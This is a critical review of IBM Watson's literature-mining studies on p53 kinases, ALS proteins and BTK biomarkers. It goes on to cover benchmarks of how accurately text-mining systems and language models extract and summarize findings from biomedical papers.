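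p53 may also have been a favorable case. Choi and colleagues later ran retrospective tests for three other proteins and reported each result as an *AUC*, the chance that a ranking places a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The three proteins scored 0.65, 0.66 and 0.68. So when the researchers compared a kinase that later turned out to be relevant with one that had not, the software put them in the right order about two times in three.

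### Twenty-six kinases on the bench

The p53 work became prospective when Choi and colleagues used abstracts available in January 2014 to rank kinases, then tested 26 of them. They chose these from the top and bottom of the ranking, using only kinases they could buy in purified form.

The researchers put each kinase through two screens. In the first, they mixed it with purified p53 and a radioactive source of phosphate for 15 minutes, then looked for radioactivity on the p53. Nine kinases gave a strong signal. In the second, they made human cells produce a tagged version of the kinase, broke the cells open, pulled the kinase out by its tag and checked whether p53 had come out with it. Twelve kinases bound p53. Six passed both screens: NEK2, PLK1, PKN1, PKN2, PAK4 and PAK6. Eleven failed both.

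The six ranked higher than chance would explain, with a p-value of about 0.005. This is the best statistical evidence that a Watson ranking contained information about an experiment nobody had yet run. Comparing the two ends of the list made a difference easier to detect, but it didn't show how well the software ranked the kinases in the middle, where most of them were. For the same reason, a laboratory working its way down the list should not expect a success rate of six out of 26.

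Passing both screens also doesn't establish that a kinase phosphorylates p53 in cells. In a test tube, a purified kinase often phosphorylates proteins that it never meets in a cell, and two proteins can bind without one modifying the other. If the two screens' results had been unrelated, about four of the 26 kinases would have passed both by chance, and six or more would have passed about 13% of the time. Choi and colleagues wrote that the two screens "are not definitive", and called the six that passed both "likely" p53 kinases.

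At least one of the six, PLK1, was not new. Kiyohiro Ando and colleagues had reported in the Journal of Biological Chemistry in 2004 that PLK1 inhibits p53 by binding and phosphorylating it. PLK1 still counts in favor of the ranking, since the software ranked it well even though it was not on the list of known cases. But its omission shows how much a claim of novelty depends on that list being complete.

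### The evidence for NEK2

Only NEK2 received a thorough investigation. It was one of the highest-ranked kinases, and biologists already knew that it helps cells divide.

Choi and colleagues first established where NEK2 acts on p53. An antibody that recognizes phosphate at one position, serine 315, gave a signal only when NEK2 was present, and mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by weight, detected phosphate at the same position. Antibodies for six other positions detected no phosphate. In human colon cancer cells, adding working NEK2 increased phosphorylation at serine 315, while adding a version with its enzyme activity disabled did not. Reducing the cells' own NEK2 lowered phosphorylation there. NEK2 also reduced the amount of p53 in cells, but not when p53 was altered so that position 315 could not take a phosphate.

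The last experiments tested how NEK2 affects p53's function, which includes making damaged cells kill themselves. About 14% of bone cancer cells given p53 showed signs of dying, compared with about 2% of those given both p53 and NEK2. NEK2 also weakened p53's ability to switch on three of its usual target genes.

These experiments support each other well, especially because disabling the enzyme and altering p53 each removed the effect. But many of them used cells forced to make unusual amounts of a protein, and the figures for dying cells average only two experiments. Choi and colleagues also acknowledged that NEK2 might affect p53 in other ways, such as by acting on other kinases that modify p53.

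It is less clear that a computer was needed to suggest NEK2. A specialist could have suspected it by analogy with Aurora kinase A, which is also active when cells divide and was already known to phosphorylate p53 at serine 315 and destabilize it. p53 and NEK2 had also been mentioned together in a 2013 paper, cited by Choi and colleagues, on a region of the NEK2 gene through which p53 represses it. A plain search for kinases mentioned alongside p53 would probably have returned NEK2, although it would have returned many others too. Choi and colleagues argued that their method takes in more than hand-curated databases do, but their article lacks the obvious comparison with a ranking of kinases by number of papers, or by number of papers that also mention p53.

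Later work by other groups confirms that the two proteins are connected, but mostly shows p53 affecting NEK2 rather than the reverse. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic Aberrations and Interaction of NEK2 and TP53*, studied multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. When they deleted the p53 gene from myeloma cells, NEK2 rose, and when they restored normal p53 to cells without it, NEK2 fell. Patients who had lost p53 and had extra copies of the NEK2 gene survived a median of 32 months, compared with 49 months for those who had only lost p53. *Mutant p53 drives the loss of heterozygosity by the upregulation of Nek2* (2020) describes a similar effect in breast cancer cells, where a mutated p53 raises NEK2. Blocking NEK2 can keep these cells from losing their remaining normal copy of the p53 gene.

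Choi and colleagues had suggested that p53 and NEK2 restrain each other in a loop. These studies support the claim that p53 restrains NEK2, which was already in the literature before Watson read it. Independent confirmation that NEK2 restrains p53, the claim that came from the ranking, is hard to find. *NEK Family Kinases*, a 2025 review, lists six proteins that NEK2 phosphorylates, and p53 is not among them. This omission does not refute the finding, since a review can easily overlook a correct result, but after seven years the finding had not become standard knowledge.

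### Ranking proteins for ALS

Bakkar and colleagues started with 11 RNA-binding proteins whose genes carry mutations linked to ALS, and ranked other RNA-binding proteins by their similarity to these. They ran two checks using known discoveries before looking for new ones.

In the first check, the researchers removed one of the 11 proteins from the list of known cases, ranked it along with the candidates, and repeated this for each of the others. Five of the 11 ranked in the top 15 out of 1,478, and ten ranked in the top 8%. The exception was angiogenin, at 713th. The AUC was 0.935.

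This check has a serious flaw. Bakkar and colleagues removed the protein from the list but kept the same table of similarities, which came from abstracts up to the end of 2015, including those reporting that the protein is involved in ALS. TDP-43, which ranked first, forms clumps in the nerve cells of nearly all ALS patients, and abstracts about it are full of the vocabulary of the disease. The software could therefore find it without predicting anything. Bakkar and colleagues nevertheless extrapolated from the check that about 90% of the ALS proteins still to be discovered should also fall in the top 8%. That does not follow, because no abstracts yet connect those proteins with ALS.

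The second check avoided this problem by using only abstracts published before 2013 and the eight proteins with known mutations at that time. Between 2013 and 2017, other groups reported ALS mutations in four more proteins. The software had ranked these four 1st, 50th, 89th and 165th out of 1,439. (The paper puts the protein ranked 89th in the top 5%, but it is just outside the top 6%.) Those ranks correspond to an AUC of about 0.95, so performance did not fall sharply without the later abstracts. Matrin 3, which ranked first, had ranked only 12th in the flawed check.

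Four proteins are very few, but this result is better than any of the retrospective ones for kinases. It is still uncertain how much of it required machine reading. Geneticists had already found ALS mutations in several proteins that process RNA, so similar proteins were natural candidates, and an RNA biologist asked for proteins like the known eight might also have produced a good list. Bakkar and colleagues did not compare the software with a biologist or with a simple ranking by number of papers.

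### The top ten in patients' tissue

For the prospective test, the researchers compared tissue from people who had died with ALS and people who had died without a neurological disease. The tissue came from the spinal cord and the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. They stained thin slices to locate each protein, and measured the amounts of the protein and its RNA in the tissue. They also measured RNA in nerve cells grown from patients' cells, and in single cells cut from the cerebellum with a laser. A protein passed if at least two of these methods showed a statistically significant difference.

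Their headline result was that eight of the top ten proteins are altered in ALS. The table shows what went into that figure.

| Rank | Protein | Earlier direct link to ALS | Result in this study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hnRNPU | No | Passed |
| 2 | SYNCRIP | No | Passed |
| 3 | RBM45 | Yes | Not retested |
| 4 | RBMS3 | No | Passed |
| 5 | SRSF2 | Yes | Differed in staining only |
| 6 | hnRNPH2 | No | Failed |
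| 7 | NUPL2 | No | Passed |
| 8 | CAPRIN1 | No | Passed |
| 9 | RBM6 | No | Failed |
| 10 | MTHFSD | Yes | Not retested |

Of the eight proteins counted as altered, five passed the new tests. The other three had earlier links to ALS. The same laboratory had reported the abnormal behavior of RBM45 in 2012, and the paper on MTHFSD was online in December 2015, in time for the analysis. It makes sense to call these three altered, but they do not count as predictions because the software had access to abstracts about them. Bakkar and colleagues give the fairer figure in their conclusion, where they count five of the seven proteins with no earlier link.

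CAPRIN1 has the best independent support. While the study was under way, another group reported finding it in the abnormal protein clumps of five patients, three with TDP-43 in their clumps and two with mutations in a different ALS gene. Watson had ranked CAPRIN1 before that paper appeared.

The standard for passing was fairly loose, since a protein could go up by one method and down by another. Staining for hnRNPU increased in patients' motor neurons, while its RNA decreased in the cerebellum. NUPL2 became more visible in some spinal cord cells, but its total amount in the spinal cord fell, which Bakkar and colleagues acknowledged as an apparent contradiction. Protein and RNA levels can diverge for real biological reasons, and different cells in a tissue can change in different ways. But more proteins will pass if a change in either direction, in either of two tissues, counts than if the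 change is specified in advance. The groups were also small, often with only three to five people for comparison.

Measurement noise is still unlikely to explain the whole result. An unaffected protein put through eight independent measurements, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would show two or more false alarms about 6% of the time, but five of the eight proteins tested passed.

The more worrying possibility is that many RNA-binding proteins are altered in ALS, wherever Watson ranks them. ALS kills nerve cells, and the affected tissue differs from healthy tissue in many ways. Bakkar and colleagues calculated that, even if 20% of all RNA-binding proteins were altered, the chance of finding eight or more altered proteins in the top ten would be less than one in 10,000. That calculation includes the three proteins already linked to ALS. For the eight proteins they tested, of which five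 passed, the chance of a result at least that good would be about one in 100. If half of all RNA-binding proteins would pass, five or more out of eight would do so 36% of the time, and the result would show no detectable contribution from the ranking.

Nobody knows what percentage of all RNA-binding proteins are altered in ALS, and the researchers tested too few controls to settle it. They tested three proteins from near the bottom of the ranking, at positions 1,453, 1,463 and 1,467, and found no difference in any of them. But if half of all RNA-binding proteins were altered, three picked at random would all be unaffected one time in eight. All three also work on transfer RNA, which carries the building blocks of proteins, while the known ALS proteins mostly work on messenger RNA, which carries the instructions. So the comparison may only show that proteins with one kind of job are more affected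 than proteins with another, which is a much cruder distinction than a ranking of 1,478 proteins. A dozen messenger RNA proteins drawn at random from the middle of the list would have been a harder test.

A protein may be altered in ALS without helping to cause the disease. The 11 proteins already linked to ALS were on the list because of mutations in their genes, which are evidence about cause. The tests on tissue collected after death provided weaker evidence, because they measured only whether a protein's amount or location differed. A protein may differ because it helps kill nerve cells, because it is part of the cells' survival response, or because dying cells make less of everything. Bakkar and colleagues searched public genetic data for ALS mutations in the genes for the top ten proteins and found none. They said that further genetic work would have to show whether the method can identify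 new disease genes.

### Merck's biomarkers

Merck KGaA wanted candidates for *pharmacodynamic biomarkers* for a drug that blocks BTK. These are substances that doctors can measure in a patient to see whether a drug is having its intended effect. Watson ranked 13,595 genes, and Hatz and colleagues checked where the 13 genes that Merck's experts had chosen fell in that ranking.

They reported that 11 of the 13 were in the top 20%, and seven in the top 5%. The top 20% of 13,595 genes is 2,719, and one of the 11, IL4I1, ranked 2,775th and was included only through rounding, so the strict count is ten. A random ranking would have put between two and three of the 13 in the top 20% on average, so the software clearly did better than chance. But a list of about 2,700 genes is much too long to amount to a choice of biomarkers. The team also did not test in the laboratory whether any gene on the list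 responds when a drug blocks BTK. The study measures agreement with experts, whose opinions came in part from the same literature.

To their credit, Hatz and colleagues ran the kind of comparison that is missing from the p53 and ALS studies. Watson's AUC was 0.82, against 0.72 for a simple count of the abstracts that each gene shares with BTK. They concluded that their method had superior predictive power. The individual ranks give a more complicated picture:

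| Gene | Abstracts shared with BTK | Rank by simple count | Rank by Watson |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNF | 49 | 10 | 3 |
| CCL3 | 9 | 84 | 506 |
| SDC1 | 4 | 186 | 654 |
| IKZF1 | 3 | 241 | 379 |
| IRF4 | 3 | 241 | 284 |
| EGR1 | 1 | 684 | 384 |
| RASGRP1 | 1 | 684 | 997 |
| EBI3 | 0 | 7,272 | 124 |
| EGR3 | 0 | 7,272 | 1,448 |
| BCL2A1 | 0 | 7,272 | 2,240 |
| IL4I1 | 0 | 7,272 | 2,775 |
| IGJ | 0 | 7,272 | 9,933 |
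| IGKC | 0 | 7,272 | 10,558 |

Tied genes share an average rank. Of the seven genes that had appeared in an abstract with BTK, five ranked better by the simple count than by Watson. A laboratory that could afford to test 300 genes would have found five of the experts' choices by counting abstracts and three with Watson.

Watson's higher AUC comes from the last six rows, where the simple count gives no information. These are also the interesting rows for anyone looking for discoveries, and EBI3's rank of 124th is impressive. But the other five genes are all below 1,400th, and two are in the bottom third of the list, where a random ordering would probably have ranked them higher. A sensible user would have counted abstracts first and used Watson for the remaining genes.

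Hatz and colleagues also checked the relations that Watson had extracted against MetaBase, a commercial, human-curated database. Of the 103 genes that Watson had listed as acted on by BTK, 98 (95%) were also in the MetaBase network, which included any gene within four steps of BTK. Four steps can reach a large share of the genes in a cell, so a match is weak evidence that Watson had read a particular sentence correctly.

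IBM employees helped write all three studies, and Scott Spangler of IBM was an author of each. Ten of the 25 authors of the p53 paper worked for IBM Watson Health, which sold the software, and IBM helped fund the work, although the authors declared no conflict of interest. The Merck study came out of the drug company's plan to explore how Watson could help its research. These ties don't make the experiments wrong, and working with the developer was the normal way to get access. But the omissions tend to favor Watson. The p53 and ALS teams left out the simple comparisons that might have made the software look unnecessary, and the ALS team's headline figure included links that other papers had already reported.

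### What became of the products

The Merck study came out on April 8, 2019. Later that month the health news site STAT reported that IBM was ending sales of Watson for Drug Discovery because too few customers were buying it. This commercial decision is poor evidence about whether the rankings were any good, but it did make them harder to check. Choi and colleagues had written that they could not release the full source code, and instead offered other scientists a free month on IBM's cloud service to try the method. Without the service, anyone who wants to compare the p53 ranking with a simple count of papers has to rebuild the software from published descriptions.

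Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for cancer patients, was the best-known medical product to carry the Watson name. Its troubles are weak evidence that Watson could not learn from the literature, although people often cite them as proof, because its advice came largely from doctors at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. Specialists there trained it by specifying how they would treat particular kinds of patient, many of them invented, and the software attached supporting papers. STAT reported in 2017 that doctors in other countries found the advice biased toward American patients and practice. In 2018 it described internal IBM documents containing examples of "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one, the software suggested giving a patient with severe bleeding a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The patient was hypothetical, and the hospital said that no real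 patient had received that advice. The episode mostly shows the danger of training a system on a small number of made-up cases from a single institution.

In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of Watson Health to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. That summer the firm turned it into a separate company named Merative.

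## How accurately do machines extract what a paper says?

A prediction can fail because the software misread a paper or because it correctly read a paper that was wrong. Misreading therefore has to be measured separately, by comparing the software's output with the text regardless of whether the text is true. In such tests, systems of Watson's generation got roughly six to nine statements in ten right, depending on how simple the statements were. Language models now extract most plain facts correctly, but they still tend to state findings more strongly or broadly than the paper does.

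### How a sentence goes wrong

Each of these invented sentences could lead a system to record something that the paper does not support.

| Sentence in the paper | Faulty record | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Drug A did not lower the activity of gene B." | Drug A lowers gene B | Negation |
| "We asked whether drug A lowers the activity of gene B." | Drug A lowers gene B | Hedging: the sentence poses a question |
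| "Loss of gene C raised the activity of gene B." | Gene C raises gene B | Direction: gene C normally holds B down |
| "Since drug A lowers gene B, as Lee showed in 2009, we gave it to patients with asthma." | New evidence that drug A lowers gene B | The finding is Lee's |
| "Drug A lowered blood pressure in mice." | Drug A lowers blood pressure in people | Species |
| "Drug A relieved pain." (The full text adds that it did so only at a dose that caused vomiting.) | Drug A is a useful painkiller | The abstract omits the dose |

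When a machine misreads negation, hedging or direction, its record contradicts the source sentence, so anyone who opens the source can catch the error. A missing dose is harder to notice because nothing in the abstract contradicts the record. When a machine mistakes a cited finding for a new one, the claim itself is unchanged, but one experiment looks like two.

An abstract may leave out details and also be more favorable than the rest of the paper, so a system can reproduce it perfectly and still misreport the study. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) cites manual audits of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis. Depending on the field, 47% to 71% of the abstracts contained spin, which is presentation that misleads readers about how well a treatment works. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant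 on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers state their main result. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion.

### Scores for IBM's software

IBM researchers were working on these problems well before Watson. In *Discovery of protein-protein interactions*, Cooper and Kershenbaum (2005) searched 12,300 abstracts for sentences that name two yeast proteins along with a suitable verb. They checked the results against the abstracts by hand and found that 53% of the interactions were right. Accuracy rose to 62% when they threw out every sentence that contained a negation word or the word "allele" (a variant of a gene). This filter is crude because it also discards reports that two proteins do not interact.

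Hedging was harder to handle, even for human checkers. Cooper and Kershenbaum describe one interaction as real but missed by their text mining because the verb "modifies" was not on their list. But the supporting sentence begins "We propose that Bet2 modifies Ypt1", which is a suggestion rather than a result.

Hatz and colleagues report how accurately Watson for Drug Discovery recognizes gene names. *Precision* is the share of extracted items that are correct, and *recall* is the share of all correct items that the software extracts. On 100 abstracts that IBM had prepared with experts, precision was 91.3% and recall was 74.0%. On 347 abstracts from a public competition, precision was 77.0% and recall was 67.8%.

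Hatz and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the competition's marking, which counted vague phrases such as "these genes" as gene mentions. IBM did not want its software to extract such phrases. Skipping them explains the lower recall, but it is less clear why it would lower precision, since a skipped phrase does not add a wrong answer. The competition may have been harder than the set IBM helped to prepare.

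These scores are for single names, but extracting a relation requires finding two. If errors on the two names were independent, the software would find both in about 55% of cases on IBM's own set (0.74 × 0.74) and in 46% on the competition set, and even then it could get the relation between them wrong.

### Reach and a million papers

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a program called Big Mechanism to extract information about how cells work from papers about cancer. *Large-scale automated machine reading discovers new cancer-driving mechanisms* (Valenzuela-Escárcega, Babur and colleagues, 2018) describes one result, a system called Reach. It is the same broad type of system as the earlier GeneWays and Microsoft's Literome. Reach could process full text and took about 4.5 seconds per paper.

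Reach uses 154 templates for grammatical patterns and a step that determines the direction of an effect. For example, from the phrase "decreased PTPN13 expression enhances EphrinB1 phosphorylation", it extracts that PTPN13 inhibits the phosphorylation. The verb alone suggests that PTPN13 promotes it, but Reach follows the grammatical links, finds "decreased" attached to PTPN13, and reverses the direction. It also works out what expressions such as "this protein" refer to.

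MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, tested Reach and four other teams' systems on 1,000 papers about one signaling pathway. An extraction counted as "largely correct" if it matched the sentence, had the right participants and type of interaction, and correctly marked whether the interaction was negated. It could pass even if the software had linked a name to the wrong gene. MITRE scored Reach jointly with another team's system, and 49% of the pair's extractions were largely correct. Reach's developers later calculated that the figure for Reach alone was 62%.

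Accuracy depends heavily on the task. When Valenzuela-Escárcega and colleagues tested Reach only on phosphorylation, in a different set of papers, its precision was 92.9% and its recall was 56.0%. More than half of the misses were compressed forms such as "phospho-p38", which Reach was not built to split.

The team then ran Reach on 1,046,662 open-access papers and added the output to a hand-curated database. They used the combined network to look for groups of genes in which a tumor usually has only one gene altered, a pattern that suggests one alteration is enough to drive the cancer. An outside cancer researcher checked 51 of the resulting hypotheses and judged 65% correct. When the team kept only interactions extracted at least twice, 21 hypotheses remained, and 80% of them were correct. If those 21 were among the original 51, about half of the other 30 were correct.

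A hypothesis counted as "correct" if the literature supported it. Nobody ran an experiment, so a false but published claim would count as a success, as in the retrospective tests of KnIT. The 65% and 80% figures therefore measure reading accuracy and are not comparable with the laboratory results for NEK2 or the ALS proteins.

The team also examined the 18 wrong hypotheses. Seven came from complicated grammar. In one case, Reach read that mutant IDH acts partly by repressing CDKN2A, but recorded that CDKN2A controls IDH. Four came from names, such as "BPA", which meant the chemical bisphenol A in the paper but is also the name of a protein. Another four came from hedging. For example, Reach took the claim that CIC activates p53 from a sentence beginning "we next investigated whether CIC promotes mutant p53". The other three had various causes.

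### Extraction with language models

A language model, a system trained to predict text, does not need hand-written templates for each kind of sentence. Creangă, Marchitan and Dinu (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction*, tested several on sentences about genetic variants and traits. The model had to decide whether the sentence reported an association, reported that there was none, or left the matter open. They scored it by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

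$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.89 on single sentences and 0.82 on whole abstracts across the three categories. These are good scores on a task that includes negation and hedging.

The models did much worse at grading an association as weak, moderate or strong from the wording and reported statistics. Given one example, o1 scored 0.38 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 0.34. Guessing among three equally common grades would score about 0.33. Extra training on the task raised Gemini's score to 0.60. These results also weaken Thelwall's comparison of abstracts and discussions, which relies on a language model to rate how strong a claim is, although Thelwall used a different model.

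GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, did not always beat older specialized programs. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing*, Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.886 for chemical names, against 0.950 for the best specialized system. For disease names, the scores were 0.691 and 0.909. For relations between chemicals and proteins, GPT-5 scored 0.616, about twelve points behind the best specialized system. However, names were scored strictly. Returning "colon cancer" when the answer key has "advanced colon cancer" counts as an error, though few readers would call it a misreading. The specialized programs had learned the key's conventions from thousands of marked examples, while GPT-5 was given five at most.

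A more practical test is whether a model can fill in the data table for a systematic review, a study that combines the results of earlier studies. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* gives a baseline from older models. For background facts about 36 studies, 82% to 92% of the entries from ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were free of error. For outcomes, which matter most, 64% of ChatGPT-4o's entries were free of error.

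In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had the newer GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro fill in 48 fields for each of eight studies of repeat knee surgery in children, 384 fields in all. Both models were fully correct in 315 fields (82%), and in 86% of the fields on outcomes. Most errors were missing minor details, such as the range beside a correct average. The two runs cost $3.22 together, and neither took more than 36 minutes.

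The paper's headline figure is that at least one model was fully correct in 95.1% of fields, but the categories in its table where that was true add up to 339 fields, or 88%. Neither model was fully correct in the other 45.

The two studies used different papers and grading rules, so the rise from 64% to 86% is only a rough measure of progress. It is still large enough to suggest that newer models misread individual facts less often.

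### Summaries that claim more than the paper

A summary can get every number right and still mislead by leaving out the conditions under which a result holds. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for this problem. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

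Two researchers coded whether each text contained a "generalized" conclusion, meaning any of three kinds of claim. A generic claim covers a whole category without a number or limit, as in "parental warmth is protective". A present-tense claim presents a study's past result as something that happens in general. An action-guiding claim recommends an action based on a result. The researchers checked only whether the summary went further than the original, not whether a broad conclusion was justified.

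The table shows how many of the 100 medical abstracts, and how many of the models' summaries of them, have a generalized conclusion. A dash means that Peters and Chin-Yee did not run that test.

| Source of text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also asks for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
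| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the overall odds of a generalized conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this resembles how people who try not to think of something think of it more, but they did not test this. They also tried only one wording, so a more specific instruction, such as to keep the past tense and name the patients studied, might work better. Setting the models to vary their wording as little as possible cut the odds by about three quarters.

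The researchers compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. This comparison included GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, but none of the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the original abstracts.

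The harm from these generalizations is harder to judge, because the coding treats very different changes alike. One abstract reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA's summary seriously overstated this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. In another case, the statement that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats became "does not significantly increase" in the summary, a change many editors would make.

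Changes of tense may account for much of the total. In the detailed breakdown for the four older models, the number of newly generalized summaries equals the number that moved from past to present tense, for every model and prompt. The study is good evidence that models loosen the wording of results, but its percentages don't measure how often models make dangerous errors.

### Newer models and the strength of evidence

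No one seems to have published a rerun of the same test on the models of 2026, but other tests suggest that the habit persists. *Faithful by Design* (2026) rated summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six qualities. The worst fault of all three was that they regularly added claims that raters could not trace to the trial record. They also tended to present results in a favorable light.

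*Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* found that GPT-5 often identified evidence as weak but still overstated the conclusion. When asked whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade in place improves arm function in people with muscular dystrophy, GPT-5 wrote that there were no randomized trials, but answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". At other times, the words "no significant" led it to classify a positive result as negative, or it confused a lack of evidence with evidence of no benefit. Earlier systems also had trouble with hedging and negation, though GPT-5 can handle far more complicated grammar than Reach could.

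In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, a GPT model and a Gemini model drafted updates to treatment advice for a type of lymphoma. Reviewers found 62 errors in the GPT drafts and 36 in the Gemini drafts. Both models often called modest effects "practice-changing". The GPT model also took the wrong data from a study 15 times and invented 12 studies. Drafting a guideline is harder than summarizing one paper, so these counts are weak evidence of how accurately models summarize single papers, but the overstatement is of the same kind as in single-paper summaries.

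One recent result is more favorable. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared summaries by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 with summaries by specialists and found no significant difference. The source was a consensus statement on rehabilitation after injury to the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee. Such a statement consists largely of recommendations, so it contains fewer cautious findings that a summary could turn into advice.

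*Generics in science communication* (2026) offers a possible reason why models overstate. Language models rated scientific conclusions, including generic ones, higher than laypeople and scientists did. ChatGPT-5 also favored generic wording for reporting science, which the people in the study disliked.

Companies have since released stronger models than these, so current systems may do better. On the evidence so far, machines misread plain facts less often than they used to, but it is unclear whether they overstate what papers say less often.

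### What repetition can repair

Reach's output became more accurate when the team kept only interactions that the system had extracted at least twice. This filter works if misreadings are random. If a system misreads one sentence in ten, independently each time, and three sentences report the same finding, taking the majority reading lowers the error rate from 10% to less than 3%.

Most claims, however, do not appear three times. In *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale*, Bachman, Gyori and Sorger (2023) ran Reach and five other reading systems on 567,507 articles and combined the output with curated databases. This produced roughly 900,000 distinct statements, 63% of which rested on a single sentence or database entry. A rule requiring two mentions would delete all of these, including claims too new for anyone to have repeated.

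Repetition does not correct a mistake that a system makes every time. Bachman and colleagues found that Reach and other systems always gave "ER" the same meaning, such as estrogen receptor, though in many papers it stands for the endoplasmic reticulum, a structure inside cells. A hundred papers about that structure could yield a hundred mentions of a false claim about the receptor, which would make the claim look very well supported. Bachman and colleagues had to correct this with separate software that chooses a meaning from the surrounding words. They also removed statements from sentences with wording such as "we tested whether", which would otherwise accumulate in the same way. Overgeneralizations can accumulate too. If a model drops "in mice" from every summary, reading more mouse studies only strengthens the false impression that the findings apply to people.

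A second system can catch such mistakes if it makes different ones. The six systems that Bachman and colleagues used extracted surprisingly few of the same statements, and a statement was more likely to be a correct reading when several systems produced it. Language models are less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on test questions and found they often agreed on the same wrong answer. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

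The knee surgery data show a similar pattern. GPT-5.2 failed to give a fully correct answer in 56 of the 384 fields, and Gemini 3 Pro in 58. If their errors had been independent, both would have failed in about eight fields rather than 45. Part of the excess must come from fields that any reader would find difficult. Vivekanantha and colleagues propose using disagreement between the models to decide which entries a person should check. The models gave the same correct or partly correct answer in 342 fields, but this method would miss the 27 of those in which the shared answer was incomplete.

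## What can language-model systems do that Watson could not?

Current language-model systems search for papers after they receive a question, read the relevant passages and write an answer that cites them. Watson for Drug Discovery extracted relations from abstracts beforehand and returned a ranked list. The newer systems can also compare papers, point out conflicts between them, and suggest experiments and explain the reasons for them. Scientists have tested some of these suggestions in the laboratory. Several worked in cultured cells, although earlier papers usually contained much of the idea.

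### From a question to a cited answer

Most of these systems rely on *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a language model answers from documents it has first searched for. FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, built a well-documented example called PaperQA2. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, describe how it gets from a question to an answer:

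1. The language model turns the question into keywords and searches for papers.
2. Software splits the papers into passages and converts each passage into a vector. A neural network chooses the numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The 30 passages closest to the question go on to the next step.
3. A language model reads each of these passages, scores its relevance and summarizes the part that bears on the question. It also sees the paper's journal and citation count.
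4. The model writes an answer from the best summaries and cites the papers behind them.

The model can also return to an earlier step. If a search turns up little, it can try other keywords, or look through a useful paper's references and the papers that cite it. In the most accurate runs it usually needed only one search, averaging 1.26 per question. But its accuracy fell significantly when the researchers forced it to follow the steps in a fixed order.

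The quiz version of Watson already ran several searches and scored the passages it found, but it used them only to choose among short candidate answers. The difference from IBM's later software for biologists is larger:

| Step | Watson for Drug Discovery | Language-model system |
|---|---|---|
| Finding text | Processed 28 million abstracts in advance | Searches after it receives the question, often in full papers |
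| Recognizing names | Looked them up in a dictionary of about 461,000 gene names and spellings | Interprets them from the surrounding text |
| Recording a finding | Stored an agent, a relation and a target | Keeps a passage or summary, which can include the dose, the species and the authors' doubts |
| Combining findings | Calculated a score for every gene by the same formula | Writes prose based on a few passages |
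| Result | A ranked list | An answer with citations |

The newer approach keeps much more of what each paper reports, but it uses far fewer papers. PaperQA2 drew on an average of 14.5 papers per question, whereas Watson's ranking for the enzyme BTK covered 13,595 genes and used every relation in its table. A paper the search misses has no effect on the answer. This brings back Swanson's problem, that the most valuable links may be ones nobody thinks to search for. A language model can help by trying search terms the user would not think of, but it doesn't make every possible comparison.

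Developers have since given the models more control over the search. *ScholarQuest* (2026) describes agents that decide when to search again and when to follow citations. In *PaperSearchQA* (2026), researchers trained this behavior with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for right answers, instead of writing out the steps by hand. They used short factual questions because the answers are easy to check. *Medea*, a system for finding drug treatments, screens each paper for relevance and type of study before using it. The diffusion and matrix methods behind Watson's rankings did not screen papers this way.

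### What the model remembers and what it looks up

A language model is also trained on a great deal of scientific text, so it can answer many questions without searching. These answers do not cover work published after the training data was collected, and they come with no source that a reader can open. If the user asks for a source, the model may make one up. According to UW-Madison Data Science's *OpenScholar*, GPT-4o invents citations 78% to 90% of the time.

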